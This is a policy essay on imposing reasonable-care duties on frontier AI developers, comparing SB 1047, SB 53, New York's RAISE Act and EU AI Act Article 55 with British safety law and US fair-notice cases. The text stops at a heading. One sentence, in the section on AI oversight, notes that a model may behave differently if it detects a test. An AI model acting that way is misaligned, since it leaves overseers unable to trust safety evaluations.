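# Enforcing Reasonable-Care Duties on AI Developers: Lessons from Hazardous Industries

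## What is a general safety duty, and which AI laws contain one?

In safety law, a general duty requires a firm to achieve a safety outcome, or to take reasonable steps towards it, but lets the firm choose the steps. A specific rule states which step the firm must take. Nuclear, offshore, rail and workplace law have combined the two for decades. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and the European Union have had to decide whether to use general duties, specific rules or both for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Legislators in California and New York have each changed their position on this.

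American federal workplace rules require the top edge of a guardrail on a raised platform to stand 42 inches above the floor, give or take three inches. This is a specific rule, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. Section 2 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 instead imposes a general duty on every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". If a worker falls, the court asks whether the employer did enough. An employer with a 42-inch rail could still lose, for instance if its staff could easily have done the job from the ground.

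A specific rule is easy to follow and enforce, but it covers only the hazards its drafters thought of. A general duty also covers hazards that nobody had encountered when the law passed, which makes it attractive for AI. However, the firm, the regulator and eventually a judge have to work out what the duty requires in each case.

### The industrial models

The British duty came out of a committee under Lord Robens, then chairman of the National Coal Board, which reported in 1972. The committee thought that Britain had too much safety law, and that hundreds of detailed regulations, divided among several inspectorates, had led people in industry to treat safety as the government's business. It wanted the main responsibility to rest with the people who create risks and those who work alongside them. It also wanted a single statute of broad duties, supplemented by fewer regulations and more codes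 of practice.

Parliament largely followed them in 1974. Section 2 of the Act requires employers to protect their employees, and section 3 requires them to run their business so that other people are not exposed to risks to their health or safety. Both duties apply so far as is reasonably practicable, which means a precaution is required unless the burden of taking it is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Section 3 is more relevant to AI, since most of the people a model might hurt have never worked for its developer. The Act also lets ministers make regulations for particular hazards and provides for approved codes of practice that give firms practical guidance. The Health and Safety Executive, the main inspectorate, can order improvements or stop dangerous work. Breaching either section is a crime even if nobody is hurt, but an injured person cannot sue for the breach itself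 and has to bring an ordinary negligence claim.

In the United States, by contrast, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created an agency, OSHA, that works mainly through specific rules like the one on guardrails. The Act also contains a General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has used the clause to cite employers over heat stroke and workplace violence when it had no federal standard for either. The clause is narrower than the British duties because it protects only employees, and only against hazards that the employer or its industry recognises.

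A safety case is a document in which a firm must show in advance that it is meeting its duties. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required the operator of every offshore installation to write one. The operator identifies how the installation could cause a major accident and argues, with evidence, that it has those risks under control. The inspectorate must accept the document before the installation may operate. The general duty still applies, so an accepted safety case does not excuse an operator who runs the installation carelessly.

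### California's attempt: SB 1047

The clearest attempt to write a general duty for AI developers was California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, whose main author was State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill did not originally include a duty of reasonable care. An early version, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certifications, advise the Attorney General on violations and issue safety standards. Developers could also claim a "limited duty exemption" by determining, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capability. One draft softened the test for this exemption by requiring developers only to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked such a capability, rather than to "reasonably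 exclude the possibility" of one. Amendments proposed in a California State Assembly committee then removed the exemption and added outside audits.

The version of the bill that both houses passed at the end of August 2024 required a developer, before putting a model to use, to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" to prevent it from "causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Reasonable care is the care a reasonable person or firm would take in the circumstances. A separate provision banned releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

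The bill set a high bar for "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. It included other harms of comparable gravity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill applied only to very large models and expensive adaptations of them. The initial thresholds for a very large model were more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train it.

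The duty came with specific requirements. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down, hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. They would also have had to write a safety and security protocol, an early form of what later laws call a framework. The California Legislature described the protocol's quality, how faithfully the developer followed it and how it compared with rivals' protocols as "relevant but not conclusive" to whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

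*Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that reasonable care is "the default standard in common law". A developer whose carelessness foreseeably injured someone could already face a negligence suit. The bill would mainly have added a public enforcer, the Attorney General, who could have asked a court for an injunction over any violation without waiting for someone to be harmed. Fines on developers would have been harder to get, because they required a breach of the safety duties that had caused harm or theft, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety.

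### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection concerned which models it covered. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or worse. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was deployed, whether it made critical decisions and whether it handled sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted any such law to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

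In his veto message, Newsom did not object to reasonable care or to general duties as such. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". Wiener still called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", in a statement carried by TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

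The veto message may not fully explain Newsom's decision. Exactly a year later he signed a successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also applies regardless of whether a model is deployed in a high-risk setting. Even if those features led him to veto SB 1047, they did not stop him from signing SB 53. SB 53 did better meet his demand for evidence, because it followed a report by an expert working group and requires the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the law's definitions every year. But the largest change, which he had not asked for in the message, was the removal of the duty of reasonable care. Technology companies had fought SB 1047, according to the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and their opposition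 to liability may have mattered more than the argument about thresholds.

### What California and New York enacted instead

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duty applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that trains models above the computing threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of the model and the risks of using it inside the company.

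The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, and the Attorney General can act if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The Act does not require the measures in the framework to be adequate, or forbid the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Unlike an offshore safety case, the framework does not need anyone's acceptance. The California Legislature did write that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but only in the Act's opening findings, which create no obligation. The rest of the Act consists largely of specific rules, such as a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

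New York followed the same course as California, but faster. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, contained a one-sentence general duty that barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after the legislature had agreed to change it. In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This is a more direct attack on general duties than anything in Newsom's veto, because a general duty leaves the required steps unspecified.

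The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), became law in March 2026. It repealed the original article, including its ban, and replaced it with text largely copied from SB 53, including the requirement to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It differs from SB 53 in requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, and in setting a 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can make rules, including further reporting and publication requirements. The Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

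### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The European Union, by contrast, kept an open-ended obligation. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers (which the Act calls "providers") of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". These models can perform a wide range of tasks and are capable enough to pose a large-scale threat to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Their providers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

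Those are outcomes, and the provider must decide how to achieve them. Unlike the British duty and SB 1047, the obligation to mitigate is not qualified by "reasonable" or "practicable". Read literally, it has no limit, and the Commission and the courts will have to set one. Other parts of the article are more definite. Providers must evaluate their models using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, carry out and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and report serious incidents "without undue delay". They may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European standard exists. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

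These obligations have applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers, had no power to enforce them for the first year. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini reports. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

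### Which of them is a general duty?

One way to sort the four texts is to ask whether a developer that has taken every step the law names has still broken the law if its model is unacceptably dangerous.

A developer that completed all the required paperwork could still have violated SB 1047, because the bill separately banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 1047 was therefore a general duty with specific rules attached. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are not general duties, because a developer complies with them if it writes a compliant framework, follows it, and reports honestly. Article 55 of the EU AI Act is mixed. A provider can complete its evaluations and reports and still breach the obligation to mitigate risk, but the article also prescribes part of the method. Of the four, Article 55 is the only one now in force that requires a developer to reduce risk regardless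 of what the developer's own documents promise.

| Law | Duty | Duty holder | Enforcer | Can injured people sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | General duty: take reasonable care against critical harm; no release at unreasonable risk | Developers of models above set computing and cost thresholds | Attorney General | No; other law unaffected |
| SB 53 (California, in force January 2026) | Not a general duty: publish a safety framework and comply with it | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Attorney General | No; existing remedies remain |
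| RAISE Act as amended (New York, from 1 January 2027) | Not a general duty: publish a safety framework and comply with it | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports | No, by express provision; existing remedies remain |
| Article 55, EU AI Act (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Mixed: assess and mitigate systemic risks, partly by prescribed methods | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | European Commission, through the AI Office | No; they may complain to the AI Office |

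As the last column shows, none of these laws lets an injured person sue for a breach. New York expressly rules out such a private right of action. California reserves SB 53's civil penalty for an action "brought only by the Attorney General", though employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. In the EU, any person or company may report a suspected violation to the AI Office (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), but a report is not a claim for damages. Someone hurt by a model would have to sue under negligence or product liability law instead, much as an injured British worker does under the 1974 Act.

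## Did general duties make hazardous industries safer, and are AI developers comparable?

British workplaces have become far less deadly since Parliament imposed general duties on employers in 1974, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the duties caused. There is even less evidence about their effect on disasters like Piper Alpha, which are closer to what AI legislators worry about than individual accidents such as falls from ladders.

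### Workplace deaths since 1974

Accidents at work killed 651 employees in Great Britain in 1974, according to HSE's *Health and Safety Executive turns 50* (2025). The provisional figure for the year to March 2026 is 126, even though it includes self-employed people, whom the 1974 figure left out (HSE, *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026*, 2026). In *Reflections on Robens* (2022), Spence, a former chief statistician at HSE, made the figures comparable across years and found that the rate of fatal injury fell by 88% between 1974 and 2019/20.

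The rate was already falling by about 3.5% a year in the 1960s, before the Act, compared with 4.8% a year after it, though the older figures are rougher. Other countries also improved about as fast. Between the mid-1970s and 2015 the rate fell by 84% in both France and Poland, and Poland was under communist rule for the first fourteen years of that period. In the United States, which relies mainly on specific rules, the rate fell by only 24%, but the American series begins in 1992 and misses OSHA's first two decades, so the smaller fall is weak evidence for general duties. Non-fatal injuries there fell by 74% from 1972.

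Spence used these countries to estimate what would have happened without the British regime, but assumed, without looking into the details, that none of them had a similar one. If some did, the comparison could hide a real effect. France, for example, is a doubtful control for at least half the period, because a 1989 EU directive requires member states to impose a general safety duty on employers.

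The decline of heavy industry also explains part of the fall. In the late 1960s about 150 people a year died in British mining and quarrying alone, roughly as many as died in all British workplaces in the late 2010s. Researchers at the University of Warwick, whose work Spence cites, attributed about 60% of the fall in non-fatal injury rates between 1986 and 2003 to people moving to safer occupations. Other rich countries went through similar shifts, so the shifts don't explain why Britain compares well with most of them. In 2018 Britain's fatal injury rate, adjusted for the mix of industries, was about half the EU average.

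Spence concluded that the improvement was due "in part" to the post-1974 regime, especially for non-fatal injuries, which had been rising in the 1960s. That seems about right. A newer HSE (2026) comparison with 35 countries also puts Britain among the safest, but it relies on statistical models. According to HSE's *Comparisons with other countries*, its data run from 2012 to 2023, so it cannot show what changed in 1974. The regime also combined the general duties with a new inspectorate that had strong powers, and nobody has separated their effects.

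The fall in deaths also covers only accidents to workers. Work-related accidents killed a further 104 people in 2025/26 who were members of the public, whom section 3 of the 1974 Act protects, and HSE reports that such deaths have risen back to pre-pandemic levels. Neither count includes disease. HSE estimates that past exposure to dust and chemicals at work still causes about 13,000 deaths a year, so accident figures can miss harms that take decades to appear.

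### Offshore safety after Piper Alpha

The general duty did not prevent Piper Alpha. The University of Portsmouth's *The UK's Health and Safety at Work Act is 50* lists it among several disasters that happened while the 1974 Act was in force, along with the King's Cross fire and the Clapham Junction rail crash. But in practice, the Department of Energy regulated offshore safety through detailed rules. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, trace these rules to licence clauses that grew out of a 1930s regime for onshore drilling. They argue that the rules encouraged companies to work through a list of requirements instead of assessing the dangers on their own platforms. Lord Cullen, whose public inquiry reported in 1990, recommended moving offshore safety to HSE and requiring safety cases, and the government did both.

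Offshore accidents killed two people in the decade to 2024, in an industry of about 23,000 workers (Moore, 2025, *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards*). This is a good record, but an industry can go ten years without a disaster like Piper Alpha through luck. Regulators therefore also count hydrocarbon releases (leaks of oil or gas that could catch fire).

Acheampong and colleagues counted 4,294 releases between 1992 and 2012, 192 of them major. After adjusting for the age, type, location and water depth of installations, they estimated that releases fell by 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2011, and attributed much of the fall to the safety case regime. Their evidence does not establish this, because the model represents the regime only by the passage of time and so cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that improved over those years. They also had no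 figures from before 1992 for comparison. When they added the oil price to the model, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant.

Their year-by-year estimates also fit the theory poorly. Releases per installation stayed close to the 1995 level until 2004, and were about 40% lower by 2008 to 2010. (The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which looks like an error.) If safety cases caused that drop, they took more than a decade to have that effect. Operators may have made large improvements before 1995, while preparing their first safety cases, but the model would not capture those.

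HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026) lists 67 releases in 2025, none of them major, down from 92 in 2024. Most of the drop came from minor leaks that operators reported only under EU rules. Without those leaks, releases fell from 62 to 56. HSE has not validated the data.

HSE's inspection findings are less encouraging than the death figures. Moore reports that in 2024 inspectors rated 30% of the topics they assessed as poor or worse and raised 616 compliance problems across 102 installations, most often over maintenance. Shortly before the thirtieth anniversary of Piper Alpha, HSE warned that operators had recently come "perilously close to disaster", according to JPT's *Offshore Industry Has Come Perilously Close to Disaster*.

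### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts their fees at more than £3 million. Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and saved the aircraft.

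Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form to fill in. In a 2013 speech to the oil industry, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said the exercise had "produced a large amount of paper" and missed obvious risks.

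He wanted to reform safety cases, not abolish them. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority. The independent authority is especially relevant to AI because the Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for its own aircraft, much as California and New York leave developers to judge their own frameworks.

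American critics doubted that safety cases would work in the United States. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers, Steinzor (2011) argued against adopting them in *Lessons from the North Sea*. The federal government had only 55 to 60 inspectors for 3,500 facilities in the Gulf, and a regulator that cannot review safety cases properly gains little from them. She also pointed to a British study that had found serious neglect of equipment in the North Sea, and objected that British safety cases are confidential. SB 53 at least avoids the confidentiality problem, because its frameworks are published.

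Steinzor also warned, as the magazine Hazards reported, that companies copy generic text from one safety document to the next, and she cited BP's conduct around the Gulf spill. But BP was operating in the Gulf under American rules, without a safety case. Companies can fill any required document with boilerplate if they expect nobody to check it. Her point about inspectors is harder to answer, because enforcing a general duty takes expert judgement.

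### Are AI developers comparable?

Seven conditions in the hazardous industries made it easier for firms to work out what their duties required, or for regulators to check whether firms had met them. Frontier AI does not fully meet any of these conditions.

| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Known hazards and accident statistics | Partly for hazards; no for statistics |
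| Settled engineering practice | No |
| A competent regulator | Partly in the EU; barely in the United States |
| A site to inspect | Partly |
| A stable plant | No |
| Harm that falls mainly on workers | No |
| Many duty holders with comparable records | No |

HSE knows that a gas leak can lead to an explosion, and it has decades of data on leaks. Legislators have named some AI hazards, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, but there is no series of past catastrophes from which to estimate the odds of another or learn which smaller incidents tend to precede one. California has been collecting incident reports for less than a year. Offshore analysts can calculate releases per installation, but it is unclear what to divide AI incidents by. Incidents per model and incidents per user could give opposite impressions of the same developer.

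Firms are also easier to compare offshore than in AI. HSE publishes the operator and installation for every release, so anyone can see that eight of the 67 releases in 2025 came from two Equinor installations, Mariner A and Mariner B, and ask why. Frontier AI developers are few, and their products and customers differ. If one reported twice as many incidents as another, it might be more careless, or it might be looking harder for them.

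An offshore inspector can also compare a platform's valves and maintenance schedules with long-standing engineering practice. AI has no practice so settled, so a court has little to measure reasonable care against. AI systems also change faster. Many North Sea installations are over 20 years old, while a frontier model may have a successor within months, and its risks can change as soon as a customer connects it to new tools. This turnover prevents developers from citing 30 years of service as evidence that a model is safe, but a developer in a hurry could easily reuse the last model's safety analysis for the next one.

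The UK's Health and Safety Executive assessed 57 offshore safety cases in 2021 and made 114 inspections (HSE, 2022). The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has had enforcement powers for four months. California leaves enforcement to its Attorney General, whose office is not a technical inspectorate, and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

It is also unclear where an AI inspector would go. An inspector would learn little about a model by looking at the racks in a data centre. The useful evidence is in training records, test results and logs, and an inspector with a legal right to those might hardly need to travel. But if the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with enough computing power can run a copy where neither the developer nor the inspector can see it.

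AI also differs from offshore oil in who gets hurt. The people who died on Piper Alpha worked offshore. Workers see the hazards every day and have an obvious reason to complain. Staff at AI companies know their models well, and California protects those who report dangers, but they are no more likely than anyone else to be victims. Someone harmed in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model or heard of its developer.

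Some of these gaps also support a general duty. If engineers have not settled on good practice, legislators will struggle to write good specific rules. Offshore oil was once a new industry too. Britain's first offshore rig, the Sea Gem, collapsed in 1965 and killed 13 workers. According to Acheampong and colleagues, the detailed rules of the following decades suited the industry badly. A general duty at least leaves the search for dangers to the developer, who knows the model best, though outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the developer has searched properly.

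Frontier AI is in some ways easier to oversee than an oil field. A staff as small as the one Steinzor thought hopeless for the Gulf could assign several people to every frontier developer. The companies that the California and New York laws mainly cover can also afford safety teams and outside testers. They can record a model's inputs, outputs and actions in great detail. They can also test a copy in a simulated emergency thousands of times without endangering anyone, although a model may behave differently if it detects the test. After an accident, investigators could run the same model on the same inputs, but only if the developer had kept the records and the law gave them access. Cullen had to reconstruct events on a platform that had largely sunk.

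## Does a duty of reasonable care give developers fair notice?

A duty of reasonable care does not specify which tests a developer must run or which safeguards it must install. Critics of SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act argued that this made the duty too vague to enforce fairly. American courts have heard the same complaint about antitrust, workplace safety and data security law, and have mostly rejected it. They have required more precision in the orders that regulators issue after finding a violation.

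The objection runs as follows:

1. The state may punish a firm only if the firm could have known beforehand what the law required.
2. A duty of reasonable care does not name the steps a developer must take.
3. In older industries custom fills that gap, but frontier AI has no settled custom.
4. So a developer cannot know beforehand what the duty requires.
5. So it is unfair to punish a developer for breaching it.

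Lawyers call the principle in line 1 fair notice. American courts derive it from the constitutional guarantee of due process, and they call a law that violates it "void for vagueness". The inference to line 4 is the weakest part of the argument, because a firm can know the standard a court will apply without having a list of steps to follow.

### Who made the objection

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, made the fullest version of this objection in a letter to Senator Wiener on 2 August. SB 1047 then required safety protocols that would "provide reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. The firm complained that the bill explained this phrase only by saying it did not mean certainty. It added that AI safety had no standardised metrics or benchmarks, so developers and auditors would both struggle with the standard. In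 its view, courts might eventually settle the meaning, but the uncertainty would discourage developers in the meantime.

By the end of the month the legislature had replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", but this did not satisfy the bill's opponents. In *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not "totally eliminate the possibility" of someone misusing it to cause critical harm. The education company DeepLearning.AI had objected to an earlier draft in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, arguing that developers could not be sure a future jury would find today's precautions reasonable. R Street's coalition letter, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, also criticised the duty of reasonable care, but mainly because the bill regulated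 how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them, and more precise wording would not have answered that complaint.

Some critics exaggerated the bill's requirements, claiming that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* pointed out that the text expressly disclaimed certainty. Similarly, the answer to CalChamber's question is that releasing an imperfectly safe model can be reasonable, because reasonable care does not require a firm to eliminate a risk. But CalChamber was right that the bill did not specify how much risk was acceptable.

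In New York, Governor Hochul objected in a memorandum that the RAISE Act lacked "adequate specificity". The passages law firms have quoted from it do not mention fair notice or the constitution. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the changes she announced, which included safety frameworks with "standardized criteria", 72-hour incident reports and a new office to receive them. None of these would have clarified what counted as an unreasonable risk, and the final amendment deleted the ban on creating one.

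City & State (2025) reported that Hochul had opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53. This suggests that she wanted a different law, not a more precise version of the one the legislature had passed. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended Act gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the legislature could have kept the ban and told the department to define it more precisely.

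### How much notice must the statute give?

American courts agree that punishment requires notice, but they require less of it for some laws than for others. The leading modern discussion is in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), a data security case decided by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. Under the cases it reviews, a criminal conviction is unfair if it depends on a reading of the law that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen. Civil laws can be less specific, and one that regulates business fails only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all".

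Even criminal laws can leave a lot to judgement. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), turpentine traders appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court against their convictions under the Sherman Antitrust Act. The Court had recently read the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade, and the traders argued that nobody could tell in advance which restraints a jury would find unreasonable. Justice Holmes replied that in many areas of law "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. The Court reversed the convictions because the judge had misinstructed the jury, but upheld the statute.

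The Court quoted Holmes again in Johnson v. United States (2015), even though it struck down a sentencing law as too vague. That law required judges to imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate how risky it was. The Court distinguished this from applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did, and said it was not casting doubt on the dozens of criminal laws that use such terms. Its examples of these terms included "unreasonable risk", the phrase in both SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act.

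A developer would have found it especially hard to get such a law struck down before anyone enforced it. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), a shop called Flipside challenged an Illinois village's rule before the village had enforced it. The rule required shops to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Justice Marshall held that, unless the rule restricted constitutionally protected conduct, Flipside had to show that the rule was vague in every application. Flipside could not, because the rule plainly covered a shop that displayed a *Marijuana Grower's Guide* close to its pipes, as Flipside did.

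SB 1047 would also have clearly applied in some cases. For example, a developer would have breached the duty of reasonable care if its own tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent and it released the model without safeguards. A developer challenging the law as vague could best have responded that publishing a model is a form of speech, since courts apply a stricter test to vague laws that inhibit speech.

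### Wyndham and the open standard

Data security is the closest analogy to AI safety because the technology changes quickly, the harm often comes through a third party, and regulators began enforcing a broad standard before anyone had written detailed rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces an old ban on "unfair" business practices that does not mention computers. In 1914, a Senate committee considered listing unfair practices in the law, but concluded that even if it listed 20, "it would be quite possible to invent others". Supporters of a general duty for AI make much the same argument.

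In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times. They took payment card details from more than 619,000 consumers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had let hotels store card details as readable text, failed to install firewalls at critical points, and let at least one hotel use "micros" as both a username and a password. Wyndham asked the courts to throw out the case, arguing that the FTC had never told companies which security measures they needed. The Washington Legal Foundation made the same argument in support of Wyndham, according to its summary, *FTC v. Wyndham Hotels & Resorts, LLC*.

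The Third Circuit had "little trouble" rejecting Wyndham's claim that it lacked fair notice. Congress had already defined an unfair practice as one likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Wyndham could tell from that definition that a court would weigh the likely harm from weak security against the cost of improving it. The judges accepted that some cases would be borderline, but held that a company is "not entitled to such precision as would eliminate all close calls". A company has fair notice if it can foresee that a court could find against it. Wyndham's case was far from borderline, since the FTC accused it of having no firewalls at critical points in its network, rather than weak ones.

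Reasonable care involves a similar comparison of risks and precautions, so a court that followed Wyndham would probably have upheld SB 1047's duty. But the decision offers limited support, because the judges were ruling only on whether the case could proceed, and the company had barely argued that the statute itself was vague. The judges also noted that a civil law with "quasi-criminal penalties" might need to be clearer. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, and Wyndham later settled without paying a fine. But SB 1047's fines could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, and the first RAISE Act provided for fines of $10 million and $30 million.

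The comparison is also harder to make for AI. A hotel company can learn from thousands of earlier break-ins, but AI developers have no such record. Two competent experts might disagree by a factor of a hundred about the chance that a model will help someone start a pandemic. A developer would know what question a court would ask, but might have little idea of the answer. This is a problem in close cases, but it does not excuse a developer that ignored an obvious danger.

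### Guidance and warnings

The lack of settled custom matters less if a developer can learn what is expected in some other way, as Wyndham could. The FTC had published a guidebook in 2007 that recommended encryption, firewalls and strong passwords. It had also filed complaints against other companies, including one in 2006 against CardSystems Solutions whose five main allegations closely matched those against Wyndham. The guidebook was not binding and the complaints were only accusations, but the Third Circuit thought that both could have helped Wyndham see the danger. The judges wondered whether it was fair to expect companies in 2008 to read FTC complaints. They were more confident that the break-ins were a warning, and that at least after the second, it "should have been painfully clear" that a court might find Wyndham's security inadequate.

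Nash also suggests that a standard doesn't need to rest on an established custom. As a federal appeals court remarked in 1999, the Supreme Court upheld the Sherman Act long before judges had developed a body of antitrust rules. Judges developed those rules by deciding cases, which was hard on the early defendants.

SeaWorld v. Perez (2014), a case under the General Duty Clause of American workplace law, comes closer to the situation of an industry with no custom. In 2010 a killer whale named Tilikum killed a trainer, Dawn Brancheau, at SeaWorld's park in Florida. Very few companies kept killer whales, and OSHA had no rule on them. OSHA cited SeaWorld under the clause and wanted physical barriers or a minimum distance between trainers and whales during shows. SeaWorld argued that it had not had fair notice of these measures. A federal appeals court disagreed, because SeaWorld had already adopted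 similar precautions after earlier incidents and could have anticipated that OSHA would require them. SeaWorld did not let trainers swim with Tilikum, who had been involved in another trainer's death in 1991. A court could likewise treat an AI developer's earlier precautions, or the safety framework it publishes, as evidence that it had fair notice.

Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented, but his main concern was the regulator's authority. He argued that close contact with whales was part of the show, and that Congress had not authorised the Labor Department to remove risks intrinsic to a sport or an entertainment. He thought the majority's logic would also let the department ban tackling in football. A developer might make a similar complaint if a regulator used a general duty to make it remove a capability that customers paid for. But Kavanaugh relied on the fact that performers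 choose to take part, and the victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have chosen the risk.

His football example also raises the problem of selective enforcement. American courts can strike down a law so vague that officials can use it against whomever they dislike, even if firms have some idea of what it requires. The judges in Wyndham declined to consider this concern because the company had not argued it properly.

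The fair-notice objection succeeded in General Electric v. EPA (1995). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had fined General Electric $25,000 over its handling of solvents contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. The court accepted the agency's reading of its own regulation as permissible but cancelled the fine, because the company could not have worked out that reading from the text. Even the EPA's own offices had disagreed about it. The court required the agency to make its reading clear with "ascertainable certainty" before punishing anyone, though a direct warning to the company would often be enough.

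Wyndham wanted the same standard. The Third Circuit explained that courts apply it when they defer to an agency's interpretation, because that interpretation may be stricter than a judge's and may change under a new president. Wyndham had insisted that the court owed the FTC no deference, so it could not claim this protection. Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General would have been in a similar position to the FTC, since a court would have decided what reasonable care meant. In New York, where the Department of Financial Services can write binding rules, developers will have a stronger claim to clear notice of what those rules require.

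Guidance and warnings would not help a developer whose model caused a kind of harm that nobody had foreseen. Legislators could protect such a developer by allowing penalties only after it had ignored a warning. That might be tolerable for hotel data, since the hackers may come back. It is a poor rule for the harms SB 1047 covered, because the first incident could involve mass casualties and the developer would pay no penalty for it. It would be better to publish guidance early, through means such as codes of practice. SB 1047 would have set up a board to do this, as thezvi explains, so its critics had a stronger case for finishing the guidance before the first penalties than for dropping the duty.

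### LabMD and the terms of the order

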